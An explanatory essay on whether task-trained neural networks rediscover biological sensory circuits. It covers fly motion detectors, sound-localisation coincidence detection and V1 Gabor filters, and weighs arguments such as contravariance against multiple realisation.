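# Trained neural networks that rediscover circuits known from sensory neuroscience

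## Three sensory circuits, and what it means for a network to rediscover one

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial neural network with the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in moving scenes, without fitting it to recordings from fly neurons. In the fly, T4 and T5 cells are the first neurons in the visual pathway to prefer one direction of motion over the opposite one. After training, the units representing these cells had become direction-selective too.

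Optimisation gave the network a solution similar to the one evolution gave the fly for the same problem. This is called convergence, and it has happened in other networks too. Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting individual neuron responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, had already trained networks on moving natural scenes and found units with many properties of the corresponding fly neurons. Networks that locate sounds or process photographs have also developed parts that look familiar to neuroscientists.

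Such a match is appealing because it seems to offer an explanation of the network. Biologists have spent some seventy years working out how insects detect motion, and their account may also hold for a trained network that contains the same circuit. Whether it does depends on how close the match is, and closer inspection can reveal differences. *Connectome-constrained networks* reported tuning results averaged over clusters of networks, from a set of 50 trained in the same way. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) examined the networks individually and found none with the correct direction selectivity in every subtype of T4 and T5. In the network that performed best on its task, one T4 subtype was only weakly direction-selective and preferred dark edges, whereas the real cell prefers light ones.

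Judging whether a network has rediscovered a sensory circuit requires knowing the biological circuit in some detail. Three circuits come up repeatedly: a motion detector from insects, a timing circuit for locating sounds, and the striped receptive fields of the mammalian visual cortex.

### Motion: the correlator

A single photoreceptor registers brightness at one spot, so its signal rises in the same way whether a bright object passes from the left or from the right. A direction detector therefore has to compare brightness at at least two spots over time.

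In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a way to do this. They had studied how beetles turn when their surroundings move, a reflex known as the optomotor response, and from the turning they inferred a circuit now called the Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator, or simply the correlator. It combines signals from two neighbouring photoreceptors. A bright spot moving rightward excites the left receptor first and the right one a moment later. The circuit delays the left signal, and if the delay roughly equals the travel time, both signals reach the next stage together. That stage multiplies them, which gives a large output. When the spot moves leftward, the same delay pushes the two signals further apart, and the product stays small.

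This half of the detector can also produce a large product when a lamp flickers in front of both receptors, although nothing has moved. The correlator therefore has a mirror-image half, which delays the right signal instead, and subtracts its product from the first half's. Flicker drives both halves equally, so the two products cancel. Rightward motion gives a positive output and leftward motion a negative one.

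The usual test stimulus is a drifting grating, a pattern of smooth light and dark stripes. Let the grating have contrast C and spatial period λ (the width of one light stripe plus one dark one, in degrees of visual angle), and let it drift at speed v. Each receptor then sees brightness go up and down v/λ times a second. This rate is the temporal frequency f, and ω = 2πf is the same quantity in radians per second. If an angle Δ separates the receptors, the right one sees what the left one saw, later by a phase φ = 2πΔ/λ:

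L(t) = C sin(ωt)

R(t) = C sin(ωt − φ)

For the delay, modellers usually take a first-order low-pass filter, which smooths its input and so lags behind it. Its one parameter is a time constant τ. Such a filter turns a sine wave into a smaller, later sine wave: it multiplies the height by g = 1/√(1 + ω²τ²) and adds a lag θ, where tan θ = ωτ. The delayed signals are

L′(t) = C g sin(ωt − θ)

R′(t) = C g sin(ωt − φ − θ)

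and the output of the detector is L′R − LR′. A product of two sines at the same frequency consists of a constant plus a ripple at twice the frequency. The ripples in the two products are identical, so the subtraction removes them, and what remains is

½C²g [cos(φ − θ) − cos(φ + θ)] = C² g sin φ sin θ.

Since g sin θ equals ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²), the response to the grating comes to

**C² · sin φ · ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²).**

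Tarawneh, Nityananda and colleagues (2017), in *Invisible noise obscures visible signal in insect motion detection*, derive a version that holds for any choice of filters. It is the product of the squared contrast, the filter gains, and the sines of two phase differences, one in space and one in time.

Each factor has a consequence that one can look for in an animal or a network. The last factor is largest when ωτ = 1, or f = 1/(2πτ). With τ = 50 milliseconds, it peaks at one half at 3.2 cycles per second (Hz). It falls to 0.29 at both 1 Hz and 10 Hz, so the detector responds about equally to a slow grating and to one moving ten times as fast.

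Speed appears in the formula only through v/λ, so the speed that drives the detector hardest depends on the period of the stripes. It is 64° per second for a 20° period and 127° per second for a 40° period. The output is also a very poor measure of speed. With receptors 5° apart, a grating moving at 60° per second gives an output of 0.50 C² if its period is 20°, but 0.14 C² if its period is 60°. The detector can also get the direction wrong, because sin φ is negative for stripes with a period between Δ and 2Δ, which gives the output the wrong sign.

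The correlator's output also depends on contrast, quadrupling when contrast doubles even if the speed stays the same. *Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) calls this property "weird" and also derives the correlator as the best possible estimator when noise is high. Biological motion detectors do tend to respond more strongly to high contrast, according to *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (Clark and Fitzgerald, 2024), and visual systems reduce the effect by adjusting their gain before or after the motion-detecting stage.

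Real insects also show this dependence on temporal frequency. Urca and Lehmann (2026), in *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips*, put thrips, insects about a millimetre long with some 60 facets per eye, inside a rotating striped drum and measured how fast they turned. With stripes of 45° period, the animals turned most strongly when the drum moved at about 150° per second. With 60°, 90° and 120° periods, the best speeds were about 215, 296 and 419° per second. Dividing each speed by its stripe period gives a temporal frequency between 3.3 and 3.6 Hz in all four cases, whereas an animal that measured speed would have had the same best speed for every period.

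Urca and Lehmann also fitted the time constant and got about 41 milliseconds, but the error of the fit hardly changed for values between 36 and 50. This behaviour is good evidence that the thrips have something like a correlator, but rather weak evidence about its exact filter.

The correlator is an incomplete model even of motion detection in flies. Its average output depends only on how brightness is correlated between pairs of points. *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* (Fitzgerald and Clark, 2015) discusses artificial patterns in which all pairwise correlations vanish and only correlations among three points remain. The correlator's average response to these patterns is zero, but flies turn in response to them. The fruit fly's motion-sensing cells also receive more kinds of input than the model's two. So when someone reports that a network has rediscovered the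 fly's motion detector, it is worth asking whether they compared it with the fly or with the correlator.

### Two other motion detectors, and when they are the same

Researchers who study mammals mostly use a different model. Adelson and Bergen (1985) plotted position along one axis and time along the other, so that a moving bar becomes a slanted line whose slope gives its speed. Motion can then be detected by detecting slant. A filter that weights brightness along a slanted strip of space and time responds strongly to motion in one direction and weakly to motion in the other.

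One such filter is not enough, because its response to a drifting grating swings between positive and negative and averages to zero. Adelson and Bergen therefore took two filters with the same slant, a quarter of a cycle apart, squared both outputs and added them. Because sin² + cos² = 1, the sum, which they called motion energy, is constant for a steadily moving grating. Subtracting the leftward energy from the rightward energy gives an opponent signal, positive for one direction and negative for the other, as in the correlator.

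The two models look nothing alike on paper. Yet for a large class of filters they give identical outputs, and the proof takes one line. Let A and A′ be the signal from one place after a faster and a slower temporal filter, and let B and B′ be the same for the neighbouring place. The correlator computes AB′ − A′B. The energy model builds its slanted filters by adding and subtracting these same four signals, and its opponent output is

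(A + B′)² + (A′ − B)² − (A − B′)² − (A′ + B)² = 4(AB′ − A′B).

The squares cancel, only the products survive, and the two models differ by a factor of four.

The equivalence requires both models to use the same filters, and each filter must be separable, meaning that it consists of a filter in space followed by a filter in time. It applies only to the final, subtracted output. The simple equivalence fails when the slanted filters are sums of three or more separable ones, although Clark and Fitzgerald note that one can still write any motion energy model as a sum of several correlators. It also fails if there are thresholds between the stages, because the order of operations then matters.

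A third detector comes from the rabbit's retina, where Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded in the 1960s. In their model, each point excites the output cell directly, while a neighbouring point inhibits it after a delay. Motion in the unwanted or "null" direction crosses the inhibitory point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. When motion is in the preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (2017) explains that the correlator delays the signal on the preferred side and enhances preferred motion, whereas the Barlow-Levick detector delays the signal on the null side and suppresses null motion.

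For weak signals, the Barlow-Levick veto model and the correlator are mathematically similar. If we write the veto model as a smooth curve N applied to excitation minus delayed inhibition, N(E − I′), and expand it as a power series, the constant and the terms in E or I′ alone do not depend on direction on average. The second-order term contains (E − I′)², whose expansion includes −2EI′. This is one point's signal multiplied by a delayed signal from its neighbour, which is a single arm of the correlator with a minus sign. For strong signals, the higher-order terms matter and the models differ more. The veto model also lacks the correlator's final subtraction, so on its own it corresponds to half a correlator at most.

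### Sound: delays and coincidences

A sound from the right reaches the right ear before the left. This gap, the interaural time difference (ITD), is a main cue to the direction of low-pitched sounds. If we treat the head as a sphere of radius r = 8.75 cm, sound from a distant source at angle α from straight ahead travels an extra distance r(α + sin α) to reach the far ear, with α in radians. At 30° the extra distance is about 9 cm, which takes sound 0.26 milliseconds. At 90° it is 22.5 cm, or 0.66 milliseconds, which is the longest gap a natural source can produce for that head and is shorter than a single nerve impulse.

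For a pure tone, the delay is equivalent to a phase shift, called the interaural phase difference (IPD). At 500 Hz, a delay of 0.26 milliseconds is a phase shift of 47°. Phase repeats every cycle, so once the largest possible delay exceeds half a cycle, which for this head happens above roughly 760 Hz, the same IPD can come from a sound on either side.

Lloyd Jeffress suggested in 1948 how a brain might measure such short intervals. Nerve fibres from each ear fire in step with the sound wave. In his model, a fibre from the left ear and a fibre from the right ear run past a row of neurons in opposite directions, so each neuron sits at a different distance along each fibre. The fibres act as delay lines because impulses take time to travel. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, which responds most when its two inputs arrive together. If a sound comes from 30° to the right, the right ear's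 impulses start 0.26 milliseconds earlier. They meet the left ear's impulses at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 0.26 milliseconds longer than its path from the left, so that neuron fires most. (At an illustrative conduction speed of 4 metres per second, the extra delay corresponds to about a millimetre of fibre.) A sound straight ahead drives the middle neuron most, and the position of the most active neuron gives the direction of the sound. Neuroscientists call this a place code.

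Jeffress's array resembles the correlator. Both circuits delay one signal and compare it with another, and a coincidence detector does approximately what a multiplier does. But Jeffress's array has a series of delays rather than one in each direction, and it lacks the correlator's subtraction step.

Barn owl anatomy broadly supports Jeffress's model. In the owl's brainstem, axons from the two ears enter opposite sides of a layer of coincidence-detecting cells, and the timing of their impulses shifts steadily with depth, as it would if the axons acted as delay lines.

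Mammals are harder to fit into the scheme. They first compare signals from the two ears in a pair of brainstem nuclei, the medial superior olives, one on each side. Cells there do respond to coincidences, but in small mammals such as gerbils, many respond best to delays near or beyond the longest that the animal's head can produce, which would be a strange way to lay out a map of directions. Natural delays instead fall on the steep flank of the tuning curve, the plot of a cell's firing rate against ITD, where the rate changes most. Many researchers therefore prefer a hemispheric code, in which each side of the brain responds more to sounds from the opposite side and the difference between the two sides' total responses gives the direction of the sound.

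*Extraction of inter-aural time differences using a spiking neuron network model* (2018) simulated the mammalian circuit from the ear to the olive and read out the ITD from the difference between the hemispheres, as this alternative proposes. The readout detected changes as small as 10 microseconds, or about one degree of direction for a human listening to a source near straight ahead. Its sensitivity depended on the slope of the tuning curves, as the hemispheric account requires. The simulation shows that the difference between the hemispheres would be enough to recover the ITD, but not whether a gerbil or a person uses it. The same paper also trained an artificial network to recover ITDs directly from the simulated spikes, so other readouts are possible.

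The dispute matters for trained networks because "delay lines and coincidence detectors", "a map of directions" and "a comparison of two hemispheres" are separate claims, and a network could support one without supporting the others.

### Early vision: simple cells and Gabor filters

The primary visual cortex, V1, is where visual signals first reach the mammalian cortex. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it. In some V1 neurons, called simple cells, the receptive field consists of elongated zones lying side by side. Light on an excitatory zone raises the cell's firing, and light on an inhibitory zone lowers it. *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* (2022) points out that the shape of the zones determines which orientation of edge or stripe drives the cell best, and their width determines how fine the stripes should be.

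A Gabor filter is the standard mathematical description of such a field. It is a pattern of stripes that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope:

G = A · exp(−x′²/2σ<sub>x</sub>² − y′²/2σ<sub>y</sub>²) · cos(2πfx′ + ϕ)

where x′ and y′ are ordinary image coordinates after a shift and a rotation,

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

(The letters f, θ and ϕ have new meanings here, following the convention of the vision literature.) The pair (x₀, y₀) sets the filter's position in the image, and θ sets its tilt. The spatial frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle. The widths σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub> set how far the envelope extends across the stripes and along them. Increasing σ<sub>x</sub> includes more stripes and makes the filter more selective for their spacing, while increasing σ<sub>y</sub> makes it more selective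 for orientation. With f = 2 cycles per degree and σ<sub>x</sub> = 0.25°, about two cycles fit in the region where the envelope is above an eighth of its peak height. The phase ϕ shifts the stripes within the envelope. At ϕ = 0 the centre is a bright bar with dark flanks, which suits a thin line, and at ϕ = 90° the centre is a boundary between bright and dark, which suits an edge. A sets the filter's overall strength.

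Multiplying the filter with the image point by point and adding up the results gives the filter's response. If time replaces one of the two spatial axes, the filter's formula describes a slanted filter of the kind Adelson and Bergen used for motion. V1 also contains complex cells, which respond to stripes of a certain orientation regardless of exactly where they fall. A common model of these cells adds the squared responses of two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart.

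A Gabor function has eight adjustable numbers, so it can fit a wide range of receptive fields. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) fitted Gabors to the units of a trained model and kept as putative simple cells those whose fit had a correlation above 0.4 with the unit's actual field. At that threshold, the Gabor accounts for 16% of the variation across the field. Most units may have fit far better than the minimum, but the phrase "Gabor-like filters" does not by itself imply a close fit.

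### How a network comes to have filters at all

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, most commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. Units in the first layer take their numbers from the network's input, such as the pixels of a few successive video frames. Units in the next layer take theirs from the first, and so on up to an output such as an estimate of velocity. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights from the pixels to a first-layer unit form a picture the size of the input, and this picture is the unit's receptive field in the same sense that a simple cell has one.

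For images, designers usually make the early layers convolutional. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position, so the network detects the same features everywhere in the image. An insect's eye similarly repeats much the same circuitry behind every facet. A correlator also needs a memory of the recent past. The designer can feed in several frames at once, in which case a "delay" is a large weight on an older frame, or give the units dynamics of their own so that their activity fades slowly.

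Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. The designer picks a measure of error, often the squared difference between the network's answer and the right one. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. For each weight, it calculates how the error would change if the weight went up slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose a network has a single weight, w = 1, and outputs w times its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. A step of 0.05 times the slope brings w to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. Real training does this for thousands or billions of weights at once, over many examples.

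Nothing in this procedure specifies a correlator or a Gabor filter. The method is called task optimisation when the error measures success at a task and has no term for agreement with recorded neurons. It also works on very small models. Fitzgerald and Clark took the correlator, added a second component that multiplies three signals instead of two, and chose the weights that gave the most accurate velocity estimates for natural photographs sliding past at speeds typical of flies. They fitted nothing to behaviour, but the model correctly predicted that flies turn in response to the three-point patterns, and in which directions, though it underestimated how strongly.

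### Four ways to match

Suppose someone trains a network on moving scenes, finds a direction-selective unit and claims that the network has rediscovered the correlator. This claim could mean several things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim of rediscovery is that the network responds to stimuli as the circuit does. For example, the unit's output peaks at 3.2 Hz whatever the width of the stripes, and it quadruples when the contrast doubles. A match found with one set of stimuli may not hold for others. *Contrast-Independent Biologically Inspired Motion Detection* (2011) adjusted several variants of the correlator until all of them responded best to the same speed, 100° per second, on a panoramic photograph of a park. With sine-wave stripes, the same variants responded best to different speeds. Even testing every possible stimulus could not distinguish a correlator from its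 equivalent energy model, because the two give the same output for every input.

A stronger claim is that the filters match, meaning that the parts of the network respond to the same patterns in space and time as the parts of the biological circuit. For the correlator, these filters would be two slightly blurred spots, side by side, one delayed relative to the other. Tarawneh and colleagues found a case in which different filters lead to different behavior, even though the later arithmetic can be identical. Insects blur the image before they compute motion, whereas mammalian motion filters ignore very broad patterns of light and dark. Praying mantises hardly respond to moving stripes broader than 100° per cycle. The correlator accounts for this because very broad stripes light up both inputs together and the subtraction cancels them. But the broad stripes still pass through the blurring filters,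 and when a visible grating is also present, the products of the two patterns no longer cancel. The model therefore predicts that stripes the mantis hardly responds to should still disturb its response to visible ones. The experiment confirmed this prediction. Noise at 0.001 cycles per degree disrupted the animals' turning as much as noise at their best frequency, about 0.03 cycles per degree. In humans, noise far from the signal's frequency has little effect.

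A match in algorithm means that the two systems go through the same steps, though Clark and Fitzgerald use the word more loosely, for any mathematical recipe that approximates a circuit's output. The correlator multiplies and subtracts, while the energy model adds, squares, adds again and subtracts. Telling them apart requires examining these intermediate steps, which *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy* (Emerson, Bergen and Adelson, 1992) did in cat V1. The experimenters flashed bars at random across the receptive fields of complex cells and worked out how the response to one bar changed when another appeared nearby a moment earlier or later. Each stage of each model predicts a different pattern of these interactions. The cells matched the energy model just before its final subtraction and matched no stage of the correlator. The detailed analysis covered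 only five direction-selective cells, but the same reasoning applies directly to networks. Standard network units add and clip but do not multiply, so a trained network that behaves like a correlator has to compute products indirectly, and the energy model's squaring is one way to do that.

The strongest claim is about causal organisation. It holds that the network has separate parts corresponding to the parts of the circuit, connected in the same way, so that damage to a part has the same effect in both. Here the two equivalent motion models come apart completely. Take a grating whose period is eight times the spacing of the receptors, moving at the best temporal frequency, and remove from each model the half that it subtracts. The average outputs, in units of C² and with the energy model scaled down by its factor of four, are:

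| | Preferred direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Either model, intact | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Correlator without its subtracted half | +0.35 | 0 |
| Energy model without its subtracted half | +0.55 | +0.20 |

Before the damage, no stimulus could distinguish the correlator from the energy model. Afterwards, the correlator no longer responds to the opposite direction, while the energy model responds to both. Such an experiment takes years of work on genetic tools or fine electrodes in an animal, but an artificial network needs only a line of code to set some weights to zero, which makes claims about its causal organisation unusually easy to check.

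Explanation transfer means taking an account of how a biological circuit works and claiming that it also holds for a trained network, or the reverse. How much of the account we can transfer depends on the levels at which the two match. If a unit shares only the correlator's responses, we can expect it to confuse a fast grating of wide stripes with a slow grating of narrow ones, because that follows from the responses alone. We cannot yet say that it does so because it multiplies a delayed signal by the signal from a neighbouring input, and we have even less basis for predicting the effect of deleting the unit that carries the delay.

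## The view that hard tasks force the same solution

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) gives a reason to expect a network and a brain to work alike, as well as respond alike, even before anyone looks inside the network. Two systems can perform an easy task in quite different ways, but a hard task has few solutions, so two systems that both manage it have probably found much the same one. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle because the set of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows.

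Their case for explanation transfer runs roughly as follows:

1. Task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B.
2. Each demand added to a task can therefore remove solutions but never add any.
3. When a task is hard enough, the solutions that remain within a given type of architecture resemble one another in the ways that matter for performing it.
4. Evolution and gradient descent both search for systems that perform well, and on some hard tasks both have succeeded.
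5. So a brain and a network of similar architecture that both perform such a task probably share a mechanism, and an account of how one works probably holds for the other.

Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology. That seems fair for the first two steps, but the third is an empirical claim that could be false. They compare telling apart two simple shapes on a grey background with sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Many different networks can do the first task, but far fewer can do the second. They advise researchers to train and test networks on the realistic version of a task from the start, because a simplified version may have many solutions that are unlike the brain's.

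No two monkeys have brains that match neuron for neuron, so neuroscientists often describe each neuron in one animal as a weighted sum of neurons in the same area of another. In Part 1, Cao and Yamins propose that to share a mechanism with an animal's brain, a network must perform the task on the kind of input the animal gets, and its units must map onto the animal's neurons in the way that one animal's neurons map onto another's. One enormous hidden layer could approximate the same behaviour, but it would fail this test. For V1, they expect something close to a one-to-one match. The test requires agreement at every stage of processing, not only in the final output, but it doesn't involve damaging either system to compare the effects.

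Their main evidence is that networks trained only to categorise photographs predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers corresponding to the wrong brain area all predicted those responses less well. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be very unlikely if the task had nothing to do with how the neurons came to respond as they do. The task doesn't fully explain the result, however. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) note in *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks with a good architecture often predict neurons well above chance too.

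### A motion detector with ten weights

The correlator is a small example of how a task's demands rule out solutions. As before, A and A′ are the faster and slower filtered signals from one place, and B and B′ are those from its neighbour. Suppose a detector can multiply any two of these signals, or square one, and then add up the products with any weights. There are ten possible products, so each detector is defined by ten weights. If the task is only to produce some output when a light flickers, nearly any choice of weights will work.

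Now add the demand that the mirror image of a scene must give the opposite output. A mirror image swaps A with B and A′ with B′. The products AB and A′B′ stay the same under this swap, so their weights must be zero. The other eight products form pairs with equal and opposite weights, which leaves four free numbers:

a(A² − B²) + b(A′² − B′²) + c(AA′ − BB′) + d(AB′ − A′B).

The output must also stay at zero when a light flickers at only one place, since nothing has moved. With B and B′ at zero, the output is aA² + bA′² + cAA′. This is zero at every moment and for every flicker only if a, b and c are all zero. This leaves d(AB′ − A′B), which is the correlator. The constant d sets its strength and which direction counts as positive.

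Training that met both demands would produce this formula every time, even though nobody had built it in. But this result depends on which operations the detector may use. If we also required that the output not change with contrast, no candidates would remain, because every product depends on contrast. We would then have to allow other operations, and the set of candidates would grow again.

The demands also determine only a formula for the output. The equivalent motion energy model passes both tests too, so making the task harder can't show which of the two algorithms a network uses.

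### What "hard" means

One objection is that "hard" has no clear definition, so if a network fails to match a brain, a defender of the view can always reply that the task must have been too easy. The 2021 definition helps only when every solution to one task also solves the other. It can't rank motion detection against sound localisation, because a system that does one need not do the other.

Yamins and Nayebi concede that the original notion of difficulty was not mathematically specific, and they offer a precise definition based on counting units. In a layer of d units that replace negative totals with zero, a unit is "used" if its total is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. A unit whose total never crosses zero could be removed, because changes to the neighbouring weights can reproduce its effect. The task's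 difficulty for that layer, m, is the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can bring the error below a chosen level.

They then prove a theorem about two networks that solve the same task. Suppose we can convert one network's totals into the other's by taking weighted sums and adding constants, both at one layer and at the next. Then at least a fraction m/d of the units in the earlier layer each match a single unit in the other network, up to scale. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80 must match. This is because a unit that the network uses puts a kink in the next layer's activity where the unit's own total crosses zero. Weighted sums can't smooth out the kink, so the other network must have a unit that bends at the same place.

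A further theorem assumes agreement only at the final layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer has redundant units, the agreement extends backwards layer by layer. The exceptions are special weight settings that make up a vanishing fraction of all possible ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

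"Hard" now has a definition, relative to an architecture and a level of error. Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is often moderate or high in real networks, and they suggest estimating it by pruning units or retraining narrower networks. They leave open whether brains are minimal and whether training tends to lead networks towards the exceptional weight settings. Until someone measures m for a task like motion detection, the theorems show that the view is coherent, but not that it applies to the fly.

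### Do harder tasks make networks more alike?

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle directly on 3,400 networks whose units feed back onto one another. The tasks included remembering the latest pulse on several channels and keeping track of position from velocity. For each setting they trained 50 networks from different random weights, and made the tasks harder by adding channels or, in one task, by lengthening a delay. As the tasks became harder, the networks became more alike in their activity over time and in their performance on trials longer than any in training, but less alike in their weights.

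Yamins and Nayebi think their theory predicts this, because networks can do the same computation with their units reordered or rescaled, or with spare units added. Reordering can't explain it here, since Huang and colleagues looked for the best pairing of units before they compared the weights. If their result holds for sensory networks, an explanation based on activity may apply across systems even when a wiring diagram does not.

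The effect of network size is also awkward for this view. Cao and Yamins suggest that when a task is simple, using a smaller network can also tighten the constraints. But Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more consistent in behaviour, activity and weights. This matters for the experiments on motion and sound because researchers often use very small networks to study sensory circuits.

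*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between rhythms and also found structurally distinct solutions for the same task and the same measure of error. In most training runs, however, one group of units stayed largely independent of the rest. A defender of the view could reply that the task was not hard enough, but we can't check this without a value for m.

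*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects to inferring that solutions are similar because there are few of them. Two very different solutions are more varied than a hundred near-copies, so the number of solutions doesn't show how similar they are. I think this inference is the weakest point in the informal argument. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems address it, but only for networks that meet their conditions.

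### Universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers who study the internal workings of trained networks arrived at a similar idea without starting from the brain. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They define a "feature" as a unit, or a weighted combination of units, that responds to something identifiable, and a "circuit" as a set of features and the weights between them. They claim that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks, which they call universality.

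Networks trained on photographs were already well known to tend to develop Gabor-like filters in their first layer. Olah and colleagues reported that features in deeper layers also recur across networks. They found curve detectors in four architectures, along with "high-low frequency detectors", which respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and coarse patterns on the other. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and the claim speculative. They wrote that showing that whole circuits recur would require finding matching features in several layers of many networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them.

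They also asked whether brains might learn the same features, and noted that neuroscientists believe curve detectors exist there. They thought the most convincing evidence would be a feature that researchers found first in a network and only later in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Analogous structure has been harder to find in language models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a later series of articles, attributes this to the way these models spread many features across shared units.

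A broader idea, related to both of these, does not require the systems to perform the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of the world. Part of their reasoning is contravariance, the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. To measure convergence, they found the pictures that a vision model represents as most similar to a given picture, found the captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted the overlap. If three of the ten nearest neighbours match, the score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, and better language models agreed more closely with vision models.

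Later tests have had mixed results. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models share a representation of meaning that reflects fine distinctions in human judgments. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained models were more similar (0.864, where 1 is a perfect match) than trained ones (0.612). This is a good reason to compare any high similarity score with a baseline. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models, shuffling the captions among the pictures 500 times to see how high the scores go by chance.

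*Convergence Without Understanding* nevertheless concludes that language models represent their inputs similarly but reason from them differently. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike but whose later processing differs between species. If the analogy holds, convergence is most likely in the first stages of vision and hearing.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports the most interesting recent result. For each word, it took the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligned these directions between models. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision-language model's internal activity for one region of an image changed the object that the vision-language model reported there. This is causal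 evidence, although the vision-language model had learned from text as well as images.

The Platonic hypothesis only loosely supports the argument about sensory circuits, because similar representations don't imply a shared circuit. Two models can represent the same pictures as similar without having a single filter in common.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right about motion, networks trained to estimate velocity from natural scenes should develop the same kind of detector, whatever their starting weights. If their inputs and parts are comparable to the fly's, they should match the fly in their filters and the steps of the computation as well as in their preferred directions. The match should improve as the scenes become noisier and more varied, and networks trained only on clean gratings should differ more from one another. It is already a difficulty for the view that none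 of the fifty fly networks got every subtype of T4 and T5 right, even though the fly's wiring constrained them as well as a task.

The view predicts that networks that learn to locate sounds among echoes and noise will all compensate for delays and detect coincidences. It doesn't straightforwardly predict Jeffress's map, because owls and small mammals seem to use different arrangements for what looks like the same task. A defender of the view has to attribute this difference to different constraints, such as head size or the range of useful frequencies. In that case, changing the simulated head or the frequencies should switch trained networks from one arrangement to the other.

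Cao and Yamins are most specific about V1. They regard its cells as the front end of a system that has to recognise objects, rather than as exact Gabor filters or the ideal solution to an efficient-coding problem. Networks trained on recognition should therefore predict V1 responses better than either simpler account, and they report that this is the case. The networks' filters should also become more like those of real cells as the recognition task gets harder. If equally realistic filters appear in networks with no demanding task, the task is not what forces them.

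For any of the three senses, the strongest evidence against the view would be a group of networks that perform a hard task equally well by different mechanisms. The view would also be weakened if networks trained on harder tasks did not match the brain better, or if removing corresponding parts affected the network and the animal differently. A mismatch on an easy task would not count against it, and Cao and Yamins allow that an animal's evolutionary history or development may have determined which circuit it uses when the task allows several. Because of these exceptions, a test is fair only if the researchers decide how hard the task is before they look inside the network.

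## The view that resemblance is weak evidence of shared mechanism

The ten-weight motion detector turned into a correlator because products of two signals were the only operations it had, but ordinary networks have much more freedom. Universal approximation theorems show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, if the layer has enough units. Other layouts can do this too, so a task that one network solves will also have solutions with quite different wiring. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for the general idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function. If so, success at a task is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it, and finding a unit that responds like a known neuron may not add much.

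### Two circuits, one preferred direction

Two very small units are enough to show the problem. Let L be 1 when a bright spot is at the left of two neighbouring points and 0 otherwise, let R be the same for the right point, and let L′ and R′ be these signals one time step late. Both units are of the standard kind that replaces negative totals with zero:

enhancing unit: max(0, L′ + R − 1)

suppressing unit: max(0, L − R′)

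The enhancing unit works like one half of the correlator and responds only when the delayed left signal and the undelayed right signal arrive together. The suppressing unit works like the Barlow-Levick detector and responds to the left point unless the delayed right signal cancels the left point's excitation.

| Total output | Enhancing unit | Suppressing unit |
|---|---|---|
| Spot moving right | 1 | 1 |
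| Spot moving left | 0 | 0 |
| Flash at the left point only | 0 | 1 |
| Spot moving right, delayed input removed | 0 | 1 |
| Spot moving left, delayed input removed | 0 | 1 |

Testing these units only with moving spots and summing the output over each pass would show no difference between them. Presenting a flash or deleting a connection reveals the difference.

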